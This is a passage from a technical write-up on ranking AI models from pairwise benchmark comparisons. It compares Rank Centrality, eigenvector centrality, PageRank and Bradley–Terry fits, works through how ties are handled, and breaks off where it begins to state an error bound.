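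Unless the accuracies are very spread out, k is close to 1. The eigenvector score is then approximately $(1 + p_i - m)/L$, so a model whose accuracy is ten percentage points above the mean gets a score about 10% above the average. The score is accuracy in different units, and it has the same errors because the formula uses the observed accuracies. If two models are in the wrong order by accuracy because of sampling error, their eigenvector scores will be in the wrong order too.

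### Rank Centrality has the same order and a wider spread

The same step works on Rank Centrality's equation, $c_i \pi_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij} \pi_j$. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_i$ to both sides gives

$$\left(c_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\pi_i = \frac{1 + p_i - a}{2}$$

where a is now the average accuracy weighted by the Rank Centrality scores. The formula for the loss total turns the bracket on the left into $\tfrac{L}{2}(1 + m - p_i)$, so

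$$\pi_i = \frac{1 + p_i - a}{L\,(1 + m - p_i)}$$

When $p_i$ increases, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the score increases. Ranking models by score therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The value of a also has a closed form. Write $g_i = 1 + m - p_i$, a number that is below 1 for models better than the average and above 1 for models worse than it. Let h be the harmonic mean of the $g_i$, which is L divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Requiring the scores to add up to 1 gives $a = 2 + m - 2h$, and the score simplifies to

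$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{L}\left(\frac{2h}{g_i} - 1\right)$$

In the running example, the $g_i$ are 0.875, 1 and 1.125, and h is about 0.990. A's score is ⅓ × (1.979/0.875 − 1) = 0.421, which matches the random walk result.

Because $g_i$ is in the denominator, the scores rise more steeply toward the top. A leads B by 0.094 and B leads C by 0.073, even though the two accuracy gaps are equal. This difference from the eigenvector scores matters if we read the scores as strengths, which the section on statistical theory covers, but it does not change the order of the models.

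Neither result holds for win rates in general, because both depend on the accuracy identity, which win rates in sport need not satisfy. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give an example in which five teams, A to E, each play the others once. The team earlier in the alphabet wins every game, except that E beats A. Ranking by wins puts A and B joint first with three wins, C third with two, and D and E joint last with one. Both the eigenvector method and the calculation used by Rank Centrality put E third, ahead of C, because E's one win was over A. Hamilton and colleagues note that ranking by wins is a strong norm in a complete tournament, and that the economist Ariel Rubinstein justified it with axioms in 1980.

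In this tournament, A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A. This cycle could not occur on a complete benchmark, where every model is marked right or wrong on every question. There, the total of a model's wins and half its ties against all opponents rises with its accuracy, so the sporting norm ranks models in the same order as accuracy, and no cycle can make the two methods depart from that order.

### Why Scorio's "spectral" method is Rank Centrality

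The previous section showed on three models that Scorio's "spectral" method gives the Rank Centrality scores. The general proof compares the two methods' matrices, which are built from the same win rates. The "spectral" matrix has $p_{ij}$ off the diagonal and model i's row sum, its total win rate against the others, on the diagonal. Since $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ for each of model i's L − 1 opponents, that row sum is $L - 1 - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the sum of $p_{ji}$ over those opponents.

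On a complete benchmark every model has L − 1 opponents, so Rank Centrality's matrix has $p_{ij}/(L-1)$ off the diagonal and $1 - c_i/(L-1)$ on it. Multiplying this matrix by L − 1 gives the "spectral" matrix, which has $p_{ij}$ off the diagonal and $L - 1 - c_i$ on it.

Scorio's Rank Centrality function stores the probabilities of leaving a model in a row instead of a column, but it transposes the matrix before each step of the iteration. The "spectral" matrix is L − 1 times the transpose of the stored one. A constant factor does not affect an eigenvector, so the two functions compute the same scores, apart from any rounding differences.

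This proof requires only that every pair of models has been compared, that the two win rates in each pair add up to 1, and that smoothing and random jumps in Rank Centrality are off, as they are by default. It doesn't use accuracy, so it would also hold for votes on chat answers if every pair of models had been compared, even if the votes contained cycles.

On a complete benchmark with ties split, textbook eigenvector centrality must also produce the same order, so its agreement with these two is not evidence that the ranking is sound either.

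### PageRank is Rank Centrality times the loss total

PageRank without random jumps satisfies $r_i = \sum_{j \ne i} (p_{ij}/c_j)\, r_j$. If $r_j = c_j \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the Rank Centrality score and $c_j$ is the loss total, the $c_j$ cancels on the right, leaving $c_i \pi_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\pi_j$. This is Rank Centrality's equation, so the PageRank scores without random jumps are $c_i \pi_i$, rescaled to add up to 1.

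Researchers have found this relation several times. Selby (2024), in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*, traces it through the literature on ranking academic journals. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed a "total influence" score for journals, which is undamped PageRank on citations, and an "influence weight", which is the same score divided by the number of references the journal gives. Selby nicknames the influence weight the "Scroogefactor" because it rewards journals that give few citations. He points out that either score can be computed from the other and the column totals, without the original table.

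Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, attach a price to each player. A bet on player i pays out the price of j every time i beats j, and costs the price of i every time i loses. The prices at which a bet on any player breaks even are called the fair-bets scores, and the condition for breaking even is Rank Centrality's equation. A player's undamped PageRank, which they call the invariant score, is the total amount that a bet on that player pays out at these prices.

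In their four-player example, a beats b and d, b beats c and d, c beats only a, and d beats only c.

| Player | Wins | Losses | Fair-bets score | Undamped PageRank (score × losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without rescaling, PageRank puts c level with a and above b, although c lost two of its three games. Multiplying scores by the number of losses helps the players that lose more.

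Slutzki and Volij compare the invariant and fair-bets methods by multiplying one column of the table by a constant. The invariant score stays the same, so a web page cannot change the ranking by repeating all its links ten times. The fair-bets score of that player is divided by the constant, relative to everyone else's. In a tournament the column holds losses, and a player who loses more should fall. They argue that a page loses nothing by linking to another, whereas a player who does not win a game loses it. They conclude that the invariant method suits web pages and the fair-bets method suits tournaments. Their argument rests on which properties one wants from a score, not on data, but a benchmark is clearly closer to a tournament, because a question that j solves and i misses counts against i.

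With split ties, the algebra also shows how PageRank departs from accuracy. From the derivation of the Rank Centrality score,

$$c_i \pi_i = \frac{(1 + p_i - a) - \pi_i}{2}$$

The first part, $1 + p_i - a$, is linear in accuracy. The second part is a deduction equal to the model's own Rank Centrality score, so it is larger for strong models than for weak ones. It arises because the walker never moves from a model to itself, which means each model receives steps only from the others.

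Undamped PageRank therefore ranks the more accurate of two models lower exactly when that model's lead in Rank Centrality is larger than its lead in accuracy.

### A reversal on ten questions

Three models answer ten questions once each. A solves all ten, B solves nine and C solves none, so they clearly rank in that order. By the accuracy identity, A's win rate is 0.55 against B and 1 against C, and B's is 0.95 against C.

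| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss total | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.95 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.503 | 0.457 | 0.040 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.555 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| PageRank, undamped | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.041 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.083 |
| PageRank, d = 0.5 | 0.403 | 0.413 | 0.184 |

PageRank ranks B first at the usual damping factor and at the other two settings. The rule above predicts this, since A leads B by 0.1 in accuracy but by 0.121 in Rank Centrality.

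The transition probabilities show where the reversal comes from:

| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 0 | 0.917 | 0.513 |
| to B | 1 | 0 | 0.487 |
| to C | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |

A never lost a question. Its loss total of 0.45 comes entirely from B's half-wins on the nine questions they both solved. C has no half-wins against A, because A solved every question and C solved none. A's column therefore has one non-zero entry, and dividing by the column sum turns it from 0.45 into 1, so a walker that follows a link from A always goes to B.

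C also missed the one question B missed, and this tie gives C half a win out of ten, a win rate of 0.05 against B. B's column therefore has two entries, and one step in twelve from B leads to C. At d = 0.85, steps from A contribute 0.85 × 0.450 = 0.383 to B's score, while steps from B contribute 0.85 × 0.917 × 0.467 = 0.364 to A's. Steps from C favor A, but the walker is rarely at C, so they add only 0.036 to A's score and 0.034 to B's. Random jumps add 0.05 to each score, leaving B ahead by 0.017.

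So B's score rises because B is the only model that ever drew with A, and B's one mistake lowers A's score by sending some of B's weight to C instead of to A. Rank Centrality uses the same two columns without rescaling them. Its walker leaves A with probability 0.45/2 = 0.225 at each step and B with probability 0.3, and the longer stays at A are enough to put A first.

Changing the damping factor does not help. Subtracting the PageRank equation for B from the one for A gives

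$$(1 + d)(r_A - r_B) = d\left(\frac{r_C}{39} - \frac{r_B}{12}\right)$$

The right-hand side is positive only if C's score is more than three times B's, but C's score is always the lower of the two. B therefore comes first for every d between 0 and 1. Smaller values of d only bring the scores closer together.

Dividing by the loss totals does help. The damped scores divided by 0.45, 0.60 and 1.95, and rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.549, 0.427 and 0.023, which are close to the Rank Centrality scores. They are not identical, because the relation between the two methods is exact only without random jumps. The order is always right, though. With damping, the equations give

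$$\frac{r_i}{c_i} = \frac{2(1-d)/L + d\,X\,(1 + p_i - b)}{2c_i + d}$$

where X is the sum of these ratios over all models and b is the average accuracy weighted by them. As with Rank Centrality, the numerator rises with accuracy and the denominator falls. PageRank divided by the loss total is therefore an accuracy ranking at any damping factor.

The same weakness appears in sport. In the five-team tournament above, undamped PageRank ranks E, which won only once, joint first with A, because A lost only to E and the walker therefore always moves from A to E. Hamilton and colleagues describe the walker as a "glory-seeker" fan who keeps switching to a team that has just beaten the current favorite. They conclude that PageRank concentrates too much on wins and ignores losses, and propose dividing by the losses. In the five-team tournament, this change moves E to third, which is better but still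 higher than its rank by wins.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of PageRank-based ranking methods in sports data*, tested how much this matters when results are noisy. They simulated leagues of teams with known strengths, in which the stronger team usually but not always wins, and compared each ranking with the true order. They set the amount of luck and the home advantage from the results of 18 real leagues in baseball, basketball, ice hockey and soccer. PageRank at d = 0.85 did better than the share of games won only when the teams had played a small fraction of their games, and that fraction shrank as luck increased. The simulated games always had a winner, so the results don't directly apply to benchmarks with ties. But they are evidence against the idea that PageRank extracts information from a complete set of results that a simple count of wins misses.

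Zhou and colleagues also propose a fix that uses losses differently. They run PageRank a second time with all the links reversed, so that weight flows from winners to losers, and subtract this "bad" score from the usual one. This variant did better than PageRank in every setting they simulated. On the ten questions, the reversed run gives A 0.169, B 0.436 and C 0.394. Subtracting these from the usual scores gives 0.281, 0.031 and −0.311, which puts A back in first place.

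### Why the reversal fades in large pools

From the closed form of the Rank Centrality scores, the lead of model i over model j is

$$\pi_i - \pi_j = \frac{2h}{L\,g_i\,g_j}\,(p_i - p_j)$$

If the fraction in front is below 1, the lead in Rank Centrality is smaller than the lead in accuracy, and undamped PageRank orders the pair correctly. If it is above 1, undamped PageRank reverses the order, as it does for A and B in the ten-question example, where the fraction is 1.21.

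With only two models, the fraction is exactly 1, whatever their accuracies. If the accuracy gap is x, the two values of g are 1 − x/2 and 1 + x/2. Their product equals their harmonic mean h, so the terms cancel. This is the two-model draw from the previous section in another form. The only exception is a win rate of exactly zero, which, by the accuracy identity, requires one model to be right on every question-trial and the other to be wrong on every one.

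As the pool grows, L dominates the denominator. When the models have similar accuracies, $g_i$, $g_j$ and h are all close to 1, so the fraction is close to 2/L. With 20 such models, a one-point lead in accuracy corresponds to a lead of only about a tenth of a point in Rank Centrality. PageRank's deduction is then far too small to reverse any ranking. Intuitively, each model gets weight from 19 others, so getting none from its own column hardly matters.

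Damping makes the exact rule messier, but it leads to a simple guarantee. PageRank ranks two models correctly whenever

$$(2c_i + d)(2c_j + d) \ge 2L$$

The loss total of the best model is the smallest, so it is enough to check that one. Rewritten in terms of accuracy, the condition says how far above the mean the best model can be before a reversal becomes possible at d = 0.85:

| Number of models | No reversal if the best model leads the mean accuracy by at most |
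|---|---|
| 3 | 13 points |
| 5 | 33 points |
| 10 | 53 points |
| 20 | 67 points |
| 50 | 79 points |

Leads within these limits guarantee that no reversal occurs, but a larger lead does not necessarily cause one. In the ten-question example, A is 37 points above the mean of 63%, well outside the limit for three models. The mathematics study by Hariri and colleagues had 20 models and mean accuracies between 33% and 62%, so no model could have been more than 67 points above the mean, and PageRank had to reproduce the accuracy ranking.

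A large pool does not ensure that PageRank orders models by accuracy, because the models must also be comparable. Take A and B from the example and add 18 models like C that solve nothing. PageRank at d = 0.85 gives B 0.164 and A 0.119, a wider reversal than with three models. A still links only to B, while B now loses a little of its score to each of the 18 others. If those 18 models solve eight of the ten questions instead, A gets 0.057, B gets 0.053 and each of the others gets 0.049, which matches the order of their accuracies. A now has ties with all 19 opponents, so the steps that leave it spread over the whole pool.

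Even in the three-model case, replacing C with a better model can restore the right order of A and B, so PageRank's ranking of the two depends on a third model that is irrelevant to how they compare. Rank Centrality's scores also shift when the pool changes, but on a complete benchmark with ties split, its relative order of any two models cannot change.

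## What changes when ties are dropped

The accuracy identity holds because a tie counts as half a win for each model. Negahban and colleagues originally defined Rank Centrality for comparisons that always have a winner and, to keep the notation simple, assumed that all compared pairs meet equally often. Applying their definition literally to a benchmark means dropping the ties and computing win rates from the remaining comparisons, which Scorio offers as an option. Some pairs then have far fewer comparisons than others, and a less accurate model can rank first.

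### One question puts B ahead of A

In the running example, the decisive win rates are 4/7 for A against B, 5/8 for A against C and 1 for B against C. The loss totals become 45/56 for A, 4/7 for B and 13/8 for C. C's only decisive wins are over A, so Rank Centrality's equation for C is $\tfrac{13}{8}\pi_C = \tfrac{3}{8}\pi_A$, which gives C 3/13 of A's score. Substituting this into B's equation, $\tfrac{4}{7}\pi_B = \tfrac{3}{7}\pi_A + \pi_C$, gives B 15/13 of A's score. B now ranks above A, although A solved five questions and B solved four.

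| Method, ties dropped | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | 0.419 | 0.484 | 0.097 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 0.414 | 0.179 |
| PageRank, undamped | 0.437 | 0.359 | 0.204 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.218 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.414 | 0.380 | 0.205 |

B leads because of its perfect record against C, which is based on a single question. Rank Centrality gives this record the same weight as A's records of 4–3 and 5–3. With the other rates unchanged, B comes first whenever its win rate over C is above 5/6. The Bradley–Terry fit uses the same decisive results but weights each pair by its number of comparisons, and it keeps A first, so the fault lies mostly in Rank Centrality's equal weighting.

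PageRank also keeps A first, but this is little evidence in the method's favor. B's only decisive losses were to A, so every link from B leads to A. Rank Centrality puts B ahead because B rarely loses, but PageRank removes that information when it divides by column sums.

The accuracy identity shows what dropping ties does in general. Let $f_{ij}$ be the share of a pair's comparisons that are decisive. The surplus of wins over losses is still $MN(p_i - p_j)$, and there are $f_{ij}MN$ decisive comparisons, so

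$$\text{decisive win rate of } i \text{ against } j = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_i - p_j}{2 f_{ij}}$$

Dropping ties instead of splitting them multiplies the accuracy gap by $1/f_{ij}$. This factor is 8/7 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. The more accurate model in each pair still wins most of the decisive comparisons, so cycles remain impossible. If $f_{ij}$ were the same for all pairs, Rank Centrality would still rank by accuracy, because the earlier derivation works with any common factor. The order can change only because some pairs tie more than others. The factor is largest for models that solve nearly the same questions.

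This limits what we can learn from simulations that add ties at random. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons among five text-generation models. The pairwise ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half the outcomes were ties. But ties distort rankings less when every pair has the same tie probability, and on a benchmark the tie rate depends on which two models are compared.

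Dropping ties can also erase differences between models. In the earlier ten-question example, A solved all ten questions, B nine and C none. A has no decisive losses, so Rank Centrality's walker eventually reaches A and never leaves. The scores are 1, 0 and 0, so B gets the same score as C. Scorio's check for connected models would not catch this because it ignores the direction of the wins.

### Which trials meet changes the record

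Hariri and colleagues pair two models' trials by position, but the trials are independent samples, so shuffling one model's trials would be equally valid. Shuffling leaves the split-tie rate unchanged, as shown earlier, but it can change the decisive rate.

Suppose that on one question A is right on 6 of 10 trials and B on 5. The number of trials on which both are right can be anything from 1 to 5:

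| Both right | Decisive record, A–B | Decisive win rate of A | Chance under random shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–4 | 0.556 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4–3 | 0.571 | 23.8% |
| 3 | 3–2 | 0.600 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 2–1 | 0.667 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 1–0 | 1.000 | 2.4% |

The split-tie rate is 0.55 in every row.

The effect of arbitrary pairing shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With 30 questions, 80 trials per question, and two models that each solve every question half the time, reshuffling the pairs typically changes the number of decisive comparisons by about 25 out of 1,200. That would move a decisive win rate of 0.55 by only about 0.001. Arbitrary pairing matters mainly when there are few trials or when the two models rarely differ.

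A simple way to avoid it is to compare every trial of one model with every trial of the other on the same question. In the example this gives 100 comparisons, of which A wins 6 × 5 = 30 and B wins 5 × 4 = 20. A's decisive win rate is 0.6, whatever the order of the trials.

Dropping ties does not make the remaining comparisons independent, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because the same answer enters many of them. With 20 models, each answer is compared with 19 others, so one lucky answer can help its model in up to 19 comparisons. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) addresses this problem for school tests, where the goal is to estimate how hard the questions are. The method randomly splits the questions each student answered into pairs that don't overlap, so that each answer is used once, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the decisive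 pairs. Repeating the split many times and averaging the estimates recovers some of the information that a single split loses.

The same idea works for ranking models if one swaps the roles and splits the models into pairs on each question. One split of 20 models uses only 10 of the 190 possible pairs, so averaging over splits matters.

### The case for dropping ties

So far, dropping ties looks like a bad idea. The argument for it comes from the Rasch model, a standard model of test results that Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability $a$ and each question a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the probability of a right answer is $e^{a-\delta}/(1+e^{a-\delta})$. If two AI models i and j answer the same question independently, then

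$$P(i \text{ right}, j \text{ wrong}) = \frac{e^{a_i-\delta}}{(1+e^{a_i-\delta})(1+e^{a_j-\delta})}$$

$$P(j \text{ right}, i \text{ wrong}) = \frac{e^{a_j-\delta}}{(1+e^{a_i-\delta})(1+e^{a_j-\delta})}$$

$$P(i \text{ wins} \mid \text{decisive}) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i}+e^{a_j}}$$

The difficulty cancels in the last line, leaving exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths $s = e^a$. Hamilton and colleagues credit the argument to David Andrich, who published it in 1978.

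For a pair whose strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1, the Rasch model gives these rates on three kinds of question:

| Question | Weaker model right | Stronger model right | Ties | Split-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 10% | 25% | 70% | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| medium | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| easy | 90% | 96.4% | 87% | 0.532 | 0.75 |

The split-tie rate depends on the mix of questions and the decisive rate does not.

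Nguyen and Zhang (2022) point out in *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* that when nothing is known about a student's ability, the student getting two questions both right or both wrong gives little information about which question is harder. Likewise, a tie between two AI models on a question of unknown difficulty gives little information about which model is better.

Votes on chatbots give some support for dropping ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry, on three sets of votes in which 30–40% of outcomes were ties. Each system predicted every vote before updating its ratings. Skipping the updates after ties improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, even though the test still included ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference,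 so the gain did not come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues also found that ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy. The gap between the two models' ratings barely affected how often they tied, though ties were slightly rarer for the most unequal pairs. The gains in predicting votes are modest and don't show that the resulting rankings are better, but the findings do suggest that a tie often reflects the prompt more than the models.

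The Rasch argument has three weaknesses when applied to benchmarks.

Dropping ties requires independent trials. In the coupled sampling that Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied, the stronger model's win rate among untied comparisons rose from 0.6 to 1 without any change in accuracy.

It also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone, apart from differences in general ability. In the running example, C solved exactly the three questions that A missed. If all eight questions were equally hard, the chance of that would be 1 in 56. Votes also depart systematically from Bradley–Terry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fitted Chatbot Arena votes among 129 models, multiplying the Bradley–Terry log-odds of a vote between related models by a constant. The constant was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A Bradley–Terry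 prediction of 60% for the better of two versions would become about 63.5%. A method that relies on Bradley–Terry to compare two versions through their results against other models would therefore understate the gap, and more votes would not fix this.

The last weakness is the most serious for ranking. Nguyen and Zhang note that under the Rasch model, the number of right answers is a sufficient statistic for ability, so knowing which questions a test-taker solved adds no information about it. When every model answers every question, the maximum-likelihood ability rises with the number of right answers. The Rasch model, which justifies dropping ties, therefore implies that accuracy gives the best available order. Decisive comparisons give strengths that don't depend on the mix of questions, but if the Rasch model is true, they can't improve the ranking of models that all answered the same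 questions.

### Smoothing, random jumps and counts

Several fixes leave out the ties but reduce the effect of small samples. One is the smoothing described earlier, which adds $\varepsilon$ wins to both sides of each pair. Negahban and colleagues interpret it as a prior belief that the two models are evenly matched, updated with the data. With $\varepsilon = 1$, B's record against C becomes 2–1, and the scores are 0.404 for A, 0.371 for B and 0.225 for C, which puts A back in first place.

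However, the result depends on $\varepsilon$. In this example, B stays first if $\varepsilon$ is below about a third. Very large values make the number of comparisons, real and added, nearly the same for every pair, so all accuracy gaps are scaled by about the same factor and the order approaches the accuracy ranking. When ties are dropped, $\varepsilon$ therefore controls how much the ranking reflects decisive rates rather than accuracy, and the data do not determine which value to use. Nguyen and Zhang used $\varepsilon = 1$ in all their experiments on real data and report that it needs little tuning.

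Random jumps are less useful here because they affect well-supported and poorly supported win rates alike. With a jump probability of 0.15, the scores are 0.403 for A, 0.461 for B and 0.136 for C. B stays ahead of A for every jump probability below 1.

A better repair is to use counts, as in Nguyen and Zhang's random walk. It resembles Rank Centrality, but the probability of moving from model i to model j is proportional to the number of decisive wins of j over i, without dividing by the pair's decisive comparisons. (They rank questions, so this again swaps the roles of models and questions.) If the Rasch model holds, the expected flow between two models still balances when the walker's probability of being at each model is proportional to its strength, because the number of decisive comparisons scales the flow in both directions equally.

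In the running example, the walker moves from C to B in proportion to B's one win over C, and to A in proportion to A's five. The scores are 8/19, 7/19 and 4/19, or 0.421, 0.368 and 0.211, with A first. On a complete benchmark, dropping ties this way is the same as counting a tie as zero for both models but keeping it in the denominator.

Using counts doesn't guarantee that models are ranked by accuracy either. Suppose A solves nine of 14 questions and C solves the other five. B solves C's five and three of A's, for a total of eight. The count-based scores are 0.407 for A, 0.424 for B and 0.169 for C. B ranks above A because C beat A on five questions but never beat B. The controlled experiment on mathematics benchmarks examines whether such reversals are common among real models.

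### Models that give ties a probability

Instead of dropping or splitting ties, one can model them. The two classic extensions of Bradley–Terry each add one number, $\nu$, that controls how common ties are. In the model Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

$$s_i \;:\; s_j \;:\; \nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}$$

In the 1967 model of Rao and Kupper, a judge calls a tie when the difference between two models is below a threshold, which gives

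$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + \nu s_j}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_j}{\nu s_i + s_j}$$

and a tie otherwise. Both make ties most likely between models of equal strength.

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model but not under the Rao–Kupper model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model splits into two steps, one that decides whether there is a tie and one that picks the winner if there isn't. The second step is plain Bradley–Terry, so decisive results alone give the right strengths. The Rao–Kupper model does not split this way. With strengths of 3 and 1 and $\nu = 2$, the stronger AI model wins 60% of comparisons and loses 14%, so it wins 81% of decisive comparisons instead of the 75% that Bradley–Terry gives for those strengths. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the decisive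 results would exaggerate the gap in strength.

On a complete benchmark, fitting Davidson's model to all the results, ties included, ranks the models in order of accuracy. Each tie contributes the square root of both models' strengths to the likelihood, so the data enter the estimate of $s_i$ only through i's wins plus half its ties. When all pairs meet equally often, this total gives the same order as accuracy. In the running example, A would come first, B second and C third, however many ties there were.

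Ameli and colleagues blame the single tie parameter for both statistical models' poor fit to the ties in Chatbot Arena. Giving every pair its own parameter would take thousands of parameters, so they instead calculate each pair's parameter by adding a contribution from each AI model. The simplest version needs 129 parameters for 129 models. Adding these contributions reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and also greatly improved the fit to wins and losses. With this method, AI models of equal strength can have different tie rates, as happens on benchmarks when models solve similar questions.

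Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, address inconsistent ties. An AI judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. They reword each prompt several times, discard the versions that produce too many contradictions and cycles, and then fit Bradley–Terry with ties split, or Davidson's model. Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong don't need this step, because if A and B have the same mark on a trial, and so do B and C, then A and C must too.

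### Both right and both wrong

The tie count combines cases where both models are right with cases where both are wrong. Chatbot Arena gives voters separate options for a tie and for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that 18.7% of the votes it analyzed were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad".

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use this extra information in what they call the grounded Rao–Kupper model, which adds a fictitious bad model with a strength of 1 to the two real ones. The probability of a "both are bad" vote is $1/(1 + s_i + s_j)$, so it falls as either model gets stronger. Models with strengths of 3 and 1 would get "both are bad" on 20% of votes, and models with strengths of 30 and 10 on about 2%, although ordinary Bradley–Terry gives both pairs the same win probabilities. The strengths therefore measure absolute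 as well as relative quality, assuming that voters apply a stable standard for what counts as bad.

On a benchmark, the marks show whether a tie was two right answers or two wrong ones. One could count each tie of the first kind as half a win for each model and drop the second kind. B and C both solved three questions and both failed four, so B's win rate over C would be (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625. Rank Centrality would then give A 0.420, B 0.350 and C 0.231. But the Rasch model provides no reason to treat the two kinds differently, since a question that both models fail is as uninformative about their order as one that both solve. The grounded model has to infer absolute quality from votes, whereas on a benchmark that quality is just the share of right answers.

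## What statistical theory guarantees

A win rate measured on a finite benchmark is an estimate. Statisticians therefore ask which scores a method would return with unlimited data, and how close to those scores it gets with limited data. Both questions require an assumption about how outcomes arise, and most of the literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Most of the literature also assumes that every comparison has a winner and that comparisons are independent.

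### What each method estimates

Suppose three AI models X, Y and Z have strengths 4, 2 and 1. X then beats Y two thirds of the time and Z four fifths of the time, and Y beats Z two thirds of the time. With unlimited comparisons the win rates equal these probabilities.

Rank Centrality recovers the strengths exactly, because the Bradley–Terry assumption balances the walker's flow between every pair of models. The other methods distort them.

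| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength, as a share | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.446 | 0.332 | 0.223 |
| PageRank, undamped | 0.381 | 0.357 | 0.262 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.270 |

All the methods put the models in the right order, but only Rank Centrality gets the strengths right. To see what eigenvector centrality estimates, split the win probability into three factors:

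$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} = \sqrt{s_i}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{s_i s_j}}{s_i+s_j}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s_j}}$$

The middle factor is the same for i against j as for j against i. If we write each score as $v_i = \sqrt{s_i}\,k_i$, the outer factors cancel in the eigenvector equation, which leaves

$$\lambda k_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\sqrt{s_i s_j}}{s_i+s_j}\,k_j$$

The fraction is one half for equally strong models and smaller for unequal ones, so $k_i$ is highest for models with many rivals of similar strength. It varies little here, from 1 for X and Z to 1.05 for Y, so eigenvector centrality estimates roughly the square root of strength. X is four times as strong as Z but scores exactly twice as high. Similarly, the two-model record of 3 to 1 gave scores in the ratio √3 to 1.

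Undamped PageRank is the Rank Centrality score times the loss total, so under the Bradley–Terry model it is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{s_i s_j}{s_i+s_j}$$

Each term is half the harmonic mean of two strengths. However strong model i becomes, the term for opponent j never exceeds $s_j$, so PageRank compresses the scores at the top of the list. If every pair has met and there are at least three models, the order is still right, because two models share the term for their own meeting and the stronger one has the larger term for every other opponent. The earlier reversal on ten questions is consistent with this because the split-tie win rates there were 0.55, 0.95 and 1, and no finite strengths produce a win rate of 1.

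### Selby's theorem on PageRank and losses

Dividing each model's undamped PageRank by its loss total removes the distortion. In the example, the loss totals are 8/15, 1 and 22/15, and the divided scores are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The divided score is Pinski and Narin's influence weight from 1976. Selby traces it back to the "fair scores" for paired comparisons that H. E. Daniels published in 1969 and had already connected with the Bradley–Terry model.

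Selby proves the result for tables of win counts, including tables in which some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose the number of times i beats j has the form $s_i x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij} = x_{ji}$. Statisticians call such a table quasi-symmetric. The expected counts of the Bradley–Terry model have this form, with $x_{ij}$ equal to the number of meetings divided by $s_i + s_j$. Now weight each of i's wins by the strength of the loser, and divide by i's losses:

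$$\frac{\sum_j s_i x_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j x_{ij}} = s_i$$

The sums cancel, so the strengths solve the equation that defines the score.

The theorem requires the observed counts to be exactly quasi-symmetric. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, sampling noise can break this condition. A quick test is to multiply wins around any three models in both directions and compare the products, which should be equal. In the running example with ties split, A over B, B over C and C over A gives 4.5 × 4.5 × 3 = 60.75, and the reverse direction gives 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 = 61.25. The products nearly match, which explains why Rank Centrality's scores reproduced the observed win rates so closely. With ties dropped, the products are 12 and 0.

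The theorem also requires PageRank without damping. A random jump is equally likely in both directions, so it upsets the balance of flows between a strong model and a weak one. At d = 0.85, the divided scores of X, Y and Z are 0.567, 0.285 and 0.148 instead of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The error is small here, but Selby leaves open how large it can get in general. Finally, chains of wins must connect every pair of models in both directions, as for any random walk with a unique long-run distribution.

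### How close Rank Centrality gets with limited data

Real win rates are noisy. Negahban and colleagues bound the resulting error for any connected comparison graph in which each compared pair meets k times. With L models, true strengths $\tilde\pi$ scaled to add up to 1, and Rank Centrality scores $\pi$, the bound is

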